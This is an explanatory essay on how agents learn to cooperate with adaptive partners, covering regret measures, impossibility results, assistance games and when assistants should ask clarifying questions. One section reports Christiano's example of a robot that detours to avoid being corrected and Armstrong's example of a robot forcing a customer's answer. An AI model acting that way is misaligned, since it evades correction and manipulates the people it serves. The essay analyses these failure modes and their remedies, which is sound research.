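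An agent that learns by reducing its external regret will therefore learn the wrong lesson from a partner like this. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) reports that when both players in a prisoner's dilemma learn this way, on average they end up defecting and get 0.2 points a round on the paper's payoff scale. Two players using tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, would get 0.6, but their external regret would grow with every round.

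The same mistake is easy to make outside game theory. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) mentions a government that learns which tax rates work best while its citizens respond, for instance by moving somewhere cheaper. The government can't evaluate a rate it never tried by assuming that no one would have moved. The paper uses policy regret, which makes the same kind of comparison as adaptive regret over a finite number of rounds.

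### A first move that cannot be undone

Low adaptive regret is a reasonable goal, but no agent can achieve it with every partner. Loftin and Oliehoek show this with a game in which the agent has two actions and the partner has three. In the kitchen example, the cook can now also give up on sharing and use her own knives. The numbers are the agent's payoffs.

| | Partner: rack | Partner: drawer | Partner: own knives |
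|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent: rack** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent: drawer** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The agent faces one of two grim-trigger partners and doesn't know which. One partner keeps the knives on the rack as long as the agent does, but switches to her own knives forever if the agent ever uses the drawer. The other does the same with the drawer, and switches if the agent ever uses the rack. With either partner, the agent would earn 2 points a round forever if it chose the right place from the start.

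The agent has to make its first move without knowing which partner it has. If it chooses the rack with probability p, its expected long-run average is 1 + p with the partner who prefers the rack and 2 − p with the one who prefers the drawer. The lower of these is highest at p = 1/2, where both equal 3/2. So the highest expected average the agent can guarantee is 3/2, although 2 was possible with either partner.

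The agent knows which partner it has after one round, but if it guessed wrong, that knowledge is useless. Neither a longer evaluation window nor a better learning algorithm would change this.

One response is to stop penalizing agents for early mistakes. Loftin and Oliehoek define a version of regret that compares the agent's earnings with what a candidate strategy could still earn after the worst possible start. In the knife game this benchmark is only 1, which the agent always reaches in the long run. Another response is to keep adaptive regret and consider only forgiving partners, which never punish a mistake permanently. Both responses lead to the question of whether an agent can reliably learn to cooperate with such a partner.

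### Flexible and open-ended partners

Forgiveness can be quick or slow. A partner is *flexible* if a window of fixed length is enough to judge each candidate strategy, whatever happened before. Formally, each strategy has a true long-run value μ. If the agent follows the strategy for s rounds, the expected distance between its average payoff and μ is at most

c × s^(−r)

for some constants c and r, with r above 1/4. With c = 1 and r = 1/2, for example, the expected error is at most 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. The constants do not depend on the history, so an agent that has made a thousand mistakes needs no longer a trial than one that has just arrived.

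If the partner is flexible, an agent can drive its adaptive regret to zero by trying each candidate for a long enough stretch and increasingly favouring those that do well. De Farias and Megiddo published the strategic experts algorithm, which has this guarantee, in 2003. Grim trigger is not flexible, because the value of cooperating with it depends on whether the agent has already defected.

Many ordinary learning rules are not flexible either. In *fictitious play*, one of the oldest, a player counts how often its partner has chosen each action and plays the best response to those frequencies. Suppose the cook in the knife game learns this way, and the agent has used the rack for 100 rounds. If the agent switches to the drawer, the cook will keep using the rack until the agent has chosen the drawer more often than the rack. The agent earns nothing for about 100 rounds and 2 points a round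 after that. If it stops trying the drawer after 50 rounds, it will estimate the drawer's value as 0.

The delay grows with the length of the history. After 1,000 rounds of the rack, the agent would get zero for about 1,000 rounds of the drawer, and it would need 4,000 rounds of the drawer in total before its average there reached 1.5. No fixed window is therefore long enough for every history. Loftin and Oliehoek mention an earlier algorithm that lets the window grow, but only more slowly than the fourth root of the number of rounds played. After 10,000 rounds, the window would be about ten rounds, ignoring constants, while a partner using fictitious play may need another 10,000 rounds to switch. The problem comes from the cook's unlimited memory. If she counted only the last 50 rounds, she would switch after about 26, whatever came earlier.

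To include partners like this, Loftin and Oliehoek define a broader class. A partner is *open-ended* if, for each candidate strategy, committing to it forever leads to the same long-run average payoff no matter what the agent did first. The agent can therefore recover from early mistakes, but there is no limit on how long recovery takes. Every flexible partner is open-ended. Fictitious play is open-ended in common-payoff games when the candidates are fixed actions.

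### The impossibility theorem

Their main result is that no learning algorithm can keep adaptive regret at zero with every open-ended partner. The proof uses an N-action version of the coordination game, with 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. The candidate strategies are the N fixed actions. For any N of at least 3 and any learning algorithm, there is an open-ended partner with which

adaptive regret ≥ ½ [(N − 2)/N − δ]²

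where δ is a positive number that can be as small as one likes. With δ close to zero, the bound is about 0.056 points a round for N = 3, 0.32 for N = 10 and 0.48 for N = 100. It approaches one half as N grows. Since a perfect match is worth 1, this is a small loss for three actions and a very large one for a hundred.

The partner in the proof keeps increasing how long the agent must commit to an action before seeing the result. How it does this depends on whether the agent's behavior eventually stabilizes.

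Suppose an agent is certain to settle on one action, and its partner begins by choosing at random. By some round the agent has almost certainly settled, and among the N actions there must be one, say the drawer, on which it had at most a 1-in-N chance of settling. From that round on, the partner chooses the drawer whenever the agent chose it in the previous round, and otherwise chooses at random. If the agent has settled on any other action, it matches the partner only 1/N of the time and never learns that the drawer would have earned 1 point a round. Its regret is at least (N − 2)/N − δ, which is about a third of a point for N = 3. Waiting longer before settling doesn't help, because the partner's plan accounts for how long the agent waits.

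If an agent never stops exploring, a partner that knows its algorithm can calculate how long it will probably stay with its current action. The partner chooses at random until that time has passed and only then starts to match. This partner is open-ended, because an agent that stayed with any action for good would eventually earn 1 point a round. But the agent almost always leaves too soon. The partner allows a wider margin for error each time the agent tries a new action, so the chance that the agent ever outlasts a prediction stays below δ, and its regret is at least (N − 1)/N − δ.

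An agent could also decide at random whether to settle or to keep exploring. The partner then uses whichever plan hurts the agent more. In the proof, the two plans do equal harm when the agent explores forever with a certain probability, which is 1/4 for three actions, and even then the agent loses at least 1/12 of a point per round. The formula above simplifies this bound and is slightly weaker, so it gives 1/18 for N = 3.

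This is a serious problem both for the agent and for anyone who wants to measure cooperation. However long an observer watches such a pair, the partner appears to act at random. The observer cannot tell from the record whether the partner would never cooperate or would have started to if the agent had persisted a little longer.

### Is such a partner contrived?

The obvious objection is that nobody behaves like this partner, which uses its full knowledge of the agent's algorithm to avoid cooperating. If both players share the reward, the partner hurts itself as much as the agent. Loftin and Oliehoek leave the partner's payoffs out of the analysis, so nothing in their model discourages this behavior.

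The theorem calls for caution for two other reasons. It matches each algorithm with a partner built to defeat it, so it doesn't describe one partner that defeats every algorithm. And if an algorithm chooses at random whether ever to settle, its partner may have to make predictions that no computer program can compute. Loftin and Oliehoek acknowledge this and leave open whether some computable algorithm could succeed with every computable open-ended partner.

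Fictitious play is also limited as evidence. It is a natural learning rule that violates the fixed-window assumption, but it isn't hard to cooperate with. If an agent keeps using the rack, the cook will soon use it too, and the agent will earn 2 points a round from then on.

Loftin and Oliehoek think that ruling out every partner without a fixed window excludes too many realistic learners. Even if a partner's limited computing power implies that some window exists, it may be far too long for an agent that also has limited computing power. They suggest assuming instead that a partner adapts only in ways that make sense given what it believes about the agent.

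They sketch two versions of this *rational adaptation*. In one, a partner prefers the simplest strategy among those it expects to do best. If the cook is certain that the agent will always use the rack, she has no reason to follow a grim trigger rule, because always using the rack is simpler and earns the same. If she thinks the rack and the drawer are equally likely, adapting is worth the extra complexity.

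The other version limits how deeply players reason about each other. Level-0 players use fixed strategies, level-1 players adapt to level-0 players, and so on up to some maximum level. This would probably rule out a partner who deliberately waits until the agent is about to give up, since it is hard to think of a plausible agent to which waiting is a best response. This seems the right kind of restriction, but Loftin and Oliehoek prove no guarantee under either version.

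### Partners with limited or fading memory

Later work has mostly restricted the partner's memory instead. Nguyen-Tang and Arora study games with many episodes of several steps each, in which an opponent responds to the policies the learner has used so far. They show how much must be assumed for policy regret to grow more slowly than the number of episodes, T.

| Opponent | Policy regret |
|---|---|
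| Remembers all past policies | Can grow in proportion to T for any learner |
| Remembers only recent policies, but its way of responding may change over time | Learning can take a number of episodes that is exponential in the length of an episode |
| Remembers only recent policies and always responds in the same way | Can still grow with the number of policies available to the learner |
| Also responds similarly to similar policies | Grows roughly with √T |

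A learner with two actions, ten states and ten steps per episode has 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, about 10³⁰. If the opponent's response to one policy doesn't help predict its response to another, the learner can try only a tiny fraction of them. The final row of the table is much more favourable because, in that case, experience with one policy does help predict the response to others.

Limiting players to a short memory is not always enough to keep regret low, because a player's own moves can carry information forward from earlier rounds. Grim trigger, for example, needs to remember only the last round. It cooperates if both players cooperated in that round and defects otherwise. If the agent defects once, grim trigger defects in the next round, and its own last move then makes it defect in every round after that. Liu and colleagues show that carrying information forward in this way can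 prevent regret from growing more slowly than the number of rounds, even when players remember only the latest round.

Liu and colleagues assume that the influence of older events on the partner fades exponentially. If two histories have the same last L rounds, the probability that the partner picks any given action can differ between them by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)), where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures memory and is not a discount factor. With γ = 0.5 and nine identical recent rounds, everything earlier can change the probability by only about 0.1%. They prove that some imperfection in the partner's memory is necessary, and they describe their fading-memory condition as almost necessary.

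It is less clear how much adaptation the condition allows. Strictly, it excludes plain tit-for-tat, which cooperates with certainty after one history and never after another. For one of the paper's efficient algorithms, which controls a weaker form of regret, γ can be at most 1/8 in a two-player game. A partner who cooperates half the time after the best treatment must then still cooperate about 44% of the time after the worst, so it barely reacts to how it is treated. Another algorithm allows stronger reactions from partners who change their strategy slowly and always leave some chance of each action.

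### Learning from how a population cooperates

In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations*, Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin (2025) imagine an AI assistant that joins surgeons who already work well together. Each surgeon has a private type, such as experienced or inexperienced, that determines her payoffs. The assistant starts with records of surgeons working with each other, then works with one surgeon for a known number of operations, each counting as a round.

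The population is assumed to have two properties. Each member is *consistent*, meaning that with high probability she has low external regret by the end of the interaction, whoever her partner is. Any two members are also *compatible*, meaning that together they do about as well as in some Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player gains by changing strategy alone. It is Pareto-optimal here if no other Nash equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for the other.

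The assistant's success depends on how well its partner does. *Altruistic regret* is how far the partner's payoff falls short of what she would get in the Pareto-optimal equilibrium that is worst for her.

Consistency alone does not guarantee that players reach the best joint outcome. In a game where matching on A gives both players 2, matching on B gives both 1 and a mismatch gives 0, two players who always choose B have zero external regret, because neither could have done better given the other's choice. Yet both get 1 when they could get 2. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues construct a case where even unlimited records of past behaviour don't help. Each player's payoff depends only on what the other does, so a surgeon's behaviour need not reveal to her assistant what she wants. The assistant can only guess, and half the time it will choose the action that gives her 2 instead of 4.

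Compatibility alone has a different problem. The members of a population could recognize each other with a secret code and refuse to cooperate with anyone who gets it wrong. Suppose a partner opens with six moves, each chosen from ten, and expects a particular reply. There are a million possible openings. If the records don't include the one the partner uses, the assistant has a 1-in-10 chance of guessing the right reply, and a wrong one can ruin the rest of the interaction. The assistant may have to imitate the population perfectly, and the data this requires grows exponentially with the length of the code.

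Even with both assumptions, an assistant without records can fail, because a population may use a short code at little loss to its members. But with records, the assistant can use a strategy called *imitate-then-commit*. It first imitates a member of the population until the pair has reached a good pattern of play. It then counts how often each combination of actions occurred, picks one of its partner's actions at random in proportion to its frequency, and commits to the mixture of actions it had played alongside that action.

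This works because the partner is consistent. Once the assistant's strategy is fixed, low external regret means that the partner must come close to her best response, which on average is worth at least as much to her as the earlier pattern. In one of their examples, if the assistant commits to a cautious approach, an inexperienced surgeon gets 7 for being cautious too, 5 for being balanced and 3 for being fast. An earlier version of the work, *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024), calls the second stage "coercive", since the partner either keeps to the established pattern or moves to something better for herself. Low external regret is a useful assumption about a partner facing a committed agent, even though external regret was a poor way to judge an agent facing an adaptive partner.

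The advantage is that the assistant needs only enough data to imitate the opening rounds. The paper's bound becomes informative only when the number of recorded interactions exceeds roughly N^(2(m+1)), where N is the number of actions and m is the number of rounds to imitate. With three actions, that is about half a million interactions for five rounds and 10²⁰ for twenty. So the method is practical, if at all, only where people settle into a good pattern very quickly.

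The result is compatible with the impossibility theorem because a consistent partner must reach low regret by a deadline. For example, a surgeon who must have low regret within a known number of operations can't keep postponing her response the way a partner with no deadline can.

### Assistance regret

The guarantees so far concern an agent that takes its partner's way of learning as given. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead design the learning rules for both sides in their version of the assistance game. The human moves first, her preference can change between rounds, and the shared reward lies between 0 and 1.

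*Assistance regret* compares their total reward with that of the best pair of fixed policies in hindsight. The human's policy assigns an action to each preference, and the assistant's assigns a response to each human action. The definition also includes a factor α between 0 and 1:

assistance regret = α × (total reward of the best pair of policies) − (total reward earned)

With α = 1, the benchmark is perfect cooperation. The algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have a guarantee for α = 1 − 1/e, about 0.63. If the best pair of policies would have averaged 0.9 a round, the human and the assistant are guaranteed to eventually average at least about 0.57.

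#### Why the factor is 0.63

The obstacle is computation. Suppose the cook has twenty gestures, and the assistant can respond to each with one of forty trays of ingredients. Each tray is right for only some dishes. If the gestures have no other effect, the cook and assistant do best by agreeing on twenty trays that together cover as many of the requested dishes as possible. There are about 138 billion ways to choose twenty trays from forty.

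Computer scientists call this the maximum coverage problem. A simple method is to repeatedly add the tray that covers the most uncovered requests. With k trays to choose, each choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible coverage. After k choices, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e, or about 0.37. So the method achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

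Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that an assistance game can encode any maximum coverage problem, so the same limit applies to learning. If RP and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm that is efficient in every round can have slowly growing assistance regret for any α above 1 − 1/e. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast randomized algorithm can solve if it may sometimes miss a "yes" but never reports a false one.

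This limit applies to the worst case. A kitchen with three gestures and ten trays has only 120 combinations, and a computer could check them all. The limit holds however long the two work together.

#### A stable human and an adaptive assistant

Even if the human could compute a good pair of policies, the assistant wouldn't have access to its half. In the algorithm of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the human simulates a central planner who chooses policies for both players based on the preferences seen so far, and then follows her part of the plan. The assistant has access only to its own possible actions, the human's action and the reward it received. It runs a separate learning algorithm for each human action and gradually learns which response tends to work.

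The analysis splits the assistance regret into two main parts. One is the planner's external regret, which is an adequate measure here because the preferences don't react to what anyone does. The other is the assistant's *tracking regret*, the gap between its reward and that of a benchmark that may change its policy a given number of times. Whenever the human changes plans, her actions may take on new meanings that the assistant has to learn. The human should therefore change plans rarely, and the assistant should adapt quickly when she does.

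The first of the two rates follows from this division of labour. If the human changes plans p times in T rounds, the assistant's tracking regret grows roughly as √(T × p). The planner in the paper changes plans about √T times, so the regret grows as T^(3/4). In 10,000 rounds, that means about 100 changes and a regret of about √(10,000 × 100) = 1,000. If the human changed plans every round, the same formula would give a regret proportional to T, and the pair might never improve.

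A shared code, agreed in advance, lowers the rate to √T. When the human changes her plan, she uses a string of actions to spell out the assistant's new policy, and the assistant adopts it without any trial and error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average regret per round is:

| Rounds | Without a shared code | With a shared code |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
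| 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

So a pair without a code needs 100 million rounds to reach the level that a pair with a code reaches in 10,000. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can improve on the √T rate. It is not known whether a pair can achieve that rate without first agreeing on a code.

The bound also depends heavily on its constants, though, and it grows with the number of actions. With ten actions for each player and the unstated constant set to 1, the bound without a code after 10,000 rounds is more than a hundred times the largest regret the pair could possibly have, so it guarantees nothing at that point. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues concede that this dependence on the number of actions may be too pessimistic. For now, the rates are better evidence of how fast the loss shrinks than of how large it will be in any realistic partnership.

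### Why one guarantee exists and the other does not

Loftin and Oliehoek require an agent to succeed with any open-ended partner, including one designed to thwart it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues choose the learning rules for both the agent and its partner, so neither faces a partner that delays on purpose. They also compare the pair's result with 63% of the best result, and they fix the whole sequence of preferences before the first round.

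That last condition is essential. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if the preferences can depend on how the two have played so far, every learning algorithm can have regret proportional to T. In their example there are N possible preferences, the human has N − 1 signals, and the assistant must name the current preference. Because the two players make their random choices separately, in every round there is some preference that the assistant will name correctly with probability at most one half. An adversary can pick such a preference each time, yet some fixed pair of policies would have been right in at least (N − 1)/N of the rounds. With three preferences and α = 1, the learners therefore fall behind the best fixed pair by at least a sixth of a point per round on average. With the 63% benchmark, the same argument gives regret proportional to T only when there are five or more preferences.

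Real people fit neither model well. A cook is unlikely to sabotage her assistant, but she won't simulate a central planner either. The assistant's half of the guarantee is less demanding. If the cook changes her habits a hundred times in 10,000 rounds for her own reasons, the assistant can still learn a good response to each habit, with a total loss of about 1,000, again ignoring constants. But if she changes them because of what the assistant does, tracking regret has the same flaw as external regret. It compares the assistant's earnings with what it could have earned from the habits she actually had, and leaves out the better habits she might have developed with a different assistant.

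## Giving up performance now to learn what the partner wants

In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' algorithm, the assistant has to try different responses to see which earn a reward. A person can often tell her assistant what she wants. But answering its questions takes up her time and delays the work, so the assistant has to judge whether an answer is worth the interruption.

### What an answer is worth

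The value of information is what an agent expects to gain by learning something before it acts, not counting what it gives up to learn it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives a simple example in an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment. A robot has to deliver an item from a store and doesn't know whether the customer wants it at home or at the office. Based on what it has observed, it assigns a probability of 60% to home and 40% to the office. The reward is 1 for the right place and 0 for the wrong one.

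If the robot acts at once, it should go to the customer's home, for an expected reward of 0.6. If it asks first and gets a reliable answer, it earns 1 minus a penalty for the delay and annoyance. The answer therefore adds 0.4 before the penalty, and the robot should ask if the penalty is smaller than that. A robot that was already 90% sure would gain only 0.1 before the penalty.

Now suppose the same customer places n orders and always wants them in the same place. If the robot never learns whether it chose correctly, it will go to her home every time and earn 0.6n on average. Asking once at the start would raise that to n, so asking is worth 0.4n. But if the first delivery reveals where she wants her orders, a robot that doesn't ask makes at most one mistake. It loses 0.4 on average on that first delivery, so asking is worth 0.4 however many orders follow.

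Many real cases fall in between. If the customer reports a wrong delivery only one time in ten, the robot keeps going to her home until she complains, and asking at the start is worth 0.4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1.

| Deliveries | No feedback | Customer reports one wrong delivery in ten | First delivery reveals the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 4 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 40 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
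| 1,000 | 400 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

So a long relationship makes a question more valuable only to the extent that the agent wouldn't learn the answer by acting. The kitchen assistant who guessed was like the robot without feedback, because she never learned where things were by searching for them. A real assistant would learn where most things are kept within a few shifts, so the estimate that asking gains 250 plates over thirty shifts is probably far too high.

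Whether the robot asks also depends on its planning horizon. With a discount factor of γ and no feedback, the answer is worth 0.4/(1 − γ) to the robot, which is 4 for γ = 0.9 and 40 for γ = 0.99. If asking a question reduces its reward by 5, the robot with γ = 0.9 will never ask, even if it goes on to make thousands of deliveries.

All of this assumes the robot understands the answer correctly. If it does so only 80% of the time, asking is worth 0.2 instead of 0.4. At 60%, asking is worth nothing, because even after hearing "office" the robot would assign both places equal probability and have no reason to change its plan.

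### A robot that avoids correction

Christiano uses the delivery robot to show what can go wrong when an agent learns and acts at the same time. He considers a simple algorithm, which finds the reward function that best explains the customer's behaviour so far and then maximises it. Here the best explanation is that she wants the item at home, so the robot scores a home delivery as 1 and an office delivery as 0, as if it were certain of what she wants.

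One route to the customer's home passes the restaurant where she is having lunch. The robot can predict that if she sees it and wants the item at the office, she will tell it, and it will do as she says. Under its current scoring, this route earns only 0.6, because there is a 40% chance that the item ends up at the office, while a detour that avoids her earns 1. The robot would therefore give up as much as 0.4 to avoid her, the same amount that a sensible robot would give up to ask her.

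A longer planning horizon makes this worse. If lunch is her only chance to correct the robot, the robot would give up as much as 0.4n over n deliveries to take the detour. Lengthening the horizon therefore gives a robot more reason to ask if it treats its goal as uncertain, and more reason to hide if it doesn't.

The obvious fixes don't help much. If the robot ignores what the customer says, it will keep delivering to her home while she protests, and it will again take the detour if she might switch it off. Christiano says that if the robot instead ignores the possibility that its goal may change, it can go round in circles in other situations and achieve nothing. It also still has no reason to seek her out.

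*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes the general problem that an agent learning new values already has some, and these can affect how willingly it learns and whether it tries to manipulate the learning process.

### Process preferences or a fixed unknown goal

Christiano offers two remedies and thinks at least one is necessary. One is to let the robot learn *preferences about process*. If someone asked the customer whether the robot should avoid her so that she can't correct it, she would predictably say no. The robot can learn this the same way it learns where she wants her deliveries. Christiano considers this approach easy to adapt to agents with limited memory and approximate reasoning, though it seems to him more ad hoc than the other remedy.

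The drawback is that the robot no longer learns only what the customer values. She doesn't care about the robot's route for its own sake, so it learns something closer to a set of robust instructions. The value of information still affects what the robot does, but only through her opinion of what it should do. If she underestimates how useful a question would be, the robot probably will too.

The alternative is to treat the goal as fixed but unknown, as an assistance game does. The robot's goal is always to deliver wherever the customer wants, and only its beliefs about that place change. It then scores the detour at 0.6 and the route past the restaurant at 1, so it has a reason to let her correct it. This works only if the definition of the robot's goal accounts for what the robot will learn later. If the definition includes only past observations, the robot goes back to avoiding her.

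This approach is more principled, but the robot has to calculate how likely each possible goal would be after any sequence of observations. This is easy with two destinations, but an exact calculation is impossible in general. The approach also raises difficult questions about how to combine conflicting preferences.

In the comments under *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (Armstrong, 2016), Christiano and Stuart Armstrong disagreed about whether a fixed definition is enough. Armstrong imagined a robot whose goal is to deliver wherever the customer says when asked, where going to the office takes more energy than going to her home. The robot would then prefer to hear "home". Suppose the extra energy lowers the reward by 0.2 and an honest customer would say "home" with probability 0.6. An honest answer then gives an average reward of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, while forcing her to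 say "home" gives 1. The robot would give up as much as 0.08 in reward to force the answer.

Christiano replied that nobody would naturally set up the problem this way. If the customer's preference exists before the robot does anything, and her words are only evidence of it, making her say "home" doesn't change where she wants the item. A robot that knows it forced the answer learns nothing from it. Armstrong objected that this argument depends on the robot's model of people. If the model treats people as perfectly rational, the robot would conclude that a person who says at gunpoint that she is happy enjoys being threatened.

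Christiano seems to be right that a robot can't gain by manipulating evidence about a fact it knows it can't change. But Armstrong's example shows that a robot with a bad enough model of people can mistake a forced answer for a sincere one. Treating the goal as a fixed unknown therefore removes one reason for the robot to avoid or manipulate the customer, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will learn what she wants.

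### How long an answer stays useful

If the robot without feedback asks only after making k of its n deliveries, the answer is worth 0.4(n − k), so its value falls by 0.4 with each delivery. Within a single long task, the value can fall much faster because later steps build on earlier ones. For example, an agent that learns halfway through that it is writing the wrong report may have to start again.

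In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a preprint from the accounting and consulting firm PwC, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this decline for language-model agents. They gave agents 84 tasks with missing information, then supplied that information in a message from a simulated user once the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions it typically needed with full instructions. For comparison, they also ran each task with full instructions from the start and with the information missing throughout. In total, they did over 6,000 runs with four models.

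The tasks came from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas has short tasks of 6 to 20 actions that require software tools, SWE-Bench Pro has code repair tasks, and TheAgentCompany simulates office work. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. A missing goal means the agent didn't know exactly what to produce, and a missing input means it didn't know where to find the data.

| What was missing | Full instructions | Told at 10% | Told at 30% | Told at 50% | Told at 70% | Told at 90% | Never told |
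|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Goal, TheAgentCompany | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early was almost as good as having it from the start, and learning it 70% of the way through was no better than never learning it. In one task, the user wanted data in a spreadsheet-friendly format, and without clarification the models chose JSON. When they learned at 10% that the user wanted a CSV file, they produced one from the start. At 50%, two of the three models had to throw away three to five actions. At 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

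Gulati and colleagues report that missing inputs stay recoverable until about halfway, and their explanation matches the delivery example. When a request mentioned a customer database without naming the right table, agents listed the tables, looked at the columns and eventually found it. They learned from the database what the user could have told them, but they could not have learned from it which file format the user had in mind.

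The evidence for these windows is thin, however. The goal results on MCP-Atlas come from 18 task-model pairs. Fourteen succeeded when the goal arrived at 10%, nine at 30% and seven at 70%. For inputs on the same benchmark, telling the agent at the halfway point scores 0.03 higher than never telling it, or about one pair in 28. The SWE-Bench Pro figures are better evidence that an input can still help at that stage.

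Gulati and colleagues' results contradict the claim in their abstract that any clarification after the middle of a task leaves the agent worse off than never asking. On SWE-Bench Pro, supplying the goal 90% of the way through raised success from 0.46 to 0.71. This may be partly because some of the repairs took only one action with full instructions, so the message arrived at the same moment in all five conditions. On TheAgentCompany, the agents failed so often even with full instructions that timing made no clear difference.

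In a separate 300 sessions, agents could choose whether to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none, although their prompt included a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to ask for it. When they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through and Claude's 50%. Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asked at the best time. But these sessions used TheAgentCompany, where the time at which the agent learned the goal had no measurable effect, so their estimate of the best time comes mostly from other tasks.

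Asking more often wasn't associated with more success either. Claude completed 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 only 3%, but the models, which date from 2025, differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to better questions. The simulated users always supplied exactly the missing text, whereas a real user might misunderstand the question, answer late or not know the answer.

Gulati and colleagues mention that LHAW, an earlier benchmark, also found agents asking questions at the wrong points. This isn't independent confirmation, because Gulati and colleagues took their tasks from LHAW. It makes sense for an agent to check the goal within its first few actions, but the exact percentages probably won't carry over to other tasks.

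### Choosing between asking and acting

An agent needs to estimate what an answer is worth before it has the answer. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant called REVOIR that does this for requests in ordinary language. It treats the conversation as an assistance game and repeats four steps:

1. A language model proposes several hypotheses about what the user wants and gives each a weight according to how well it fits the conversation.
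2. REVOIR drafts one or more possible actions, scores each against every hypothesis and takes the weighted average. The best score, minus the cost to the user, is the value of acting now.
3. It also drafts several questions. For each, it picks hypotheses according to their weights, simulates the user's answers, updates the weights and calculates how well it could then act. It subtracts what it costs the user to read the question and answer it.
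4. It asks if the best question is worth more than acting now, and otherwise it acts.

Many other methods choose the question that most reduces uncertainty about the user's intent. That can waste the user's time. If the delivery robot didn't know which of twenty colleagues would sign for the item, asking would remove a lot of uncertainty, but the answer wouldn't change where the robot went.

REVOIR also considers the case where the user can correct the robot afterwards. Suppose the customer always redirects the robot after a wrong delivery, and each correction lowers the reward by k, including the wasted trip. The robot needs a correction 40% of the time if it acts first, so its average reward is 1 − 0.4k. If asking a question lowers the reward by c, asking first gives 1 − c. Asking is therefore better only if k is more than 2.5 times c. An assistant that drafts emails can often write one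 without asking and let the user fix it, but an assistant that sends them should be more careful.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. When the conversation ended with the assistant's answer, REVOIR answered more correctly than agents that reason step by step without tracking hypotheses. Methods based on reducing uncertainty came close, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

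When users could correct the answers, every method could have asked fewer questions, but in tests with the small model Llama-3.1-8B, only REVOIR did. It also needed fewer clarifications in total, counting both questions and corrections, while the other methods needed more. When GPT-5.4-mini was set to reason for longer, it asked for very few clarifications, and its answers didn't consistently improve. It seems to have used the extra reasoning to answer the request as written.

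The other test was ADAPT, a simulated household where an assistant prepares meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users' preferences in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users from the benchmark's training set and 56.0% for new users. A model that earlier researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also scored about six percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked.

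It is a little suspicious that REVOIR beat the assistant that always asks, because questions carried almost no penalty in this test and a good reasoner shouldn't do worse with more answers. REVOIR must therefore have made better use of the information it had, probably helped by the examples of other users. Without those examples, it only roughly matched the assistant that always asks, though it asked one-eleventh as many questions. This is good evidence that REVOIR chose its questions well, but weaker evidence that those choices explain its whole lead.

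These users were simulated, like those in the PwC experiments. In 72 of 89 cases, human reviewers agreed with the simulated users about whether to accept an answer, but real people may be less patient and less consistent.

REVOIR's more important limitation for long relationships is that it looks only one step ahead. It assumes it will act right after getting an answer, so it can miss the value of a question that is useful only together with a later one. It could also undervalue answers that apply to future tasks. Over a hundred deliveries without feedback, the right answer is worth 40, but an assistant that considers only the current delivery would value it at 0.4. To avoid this, the designer would have to include the later deliveries in the reward.

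### Asking before an irreversible mistake

Acting sometimes reveals what the partner wants too late for the agent to use it. In the knife game of Loftin and Oliehoek, the first round reveals which cook the agent has, but a wrong guess lowers the agent's payoff in that round and reduces it from 2 to 1 in every later round. If each cook is equally likely, asking someone who knows the cook before play begins raises the expected total payoff by (n + 1)/2 over n rounds, or 50.5 over a hundred. Asking after the first round adds nothing. A long relationship therefore also raises the value of asking when acting would reveal the answer too late.

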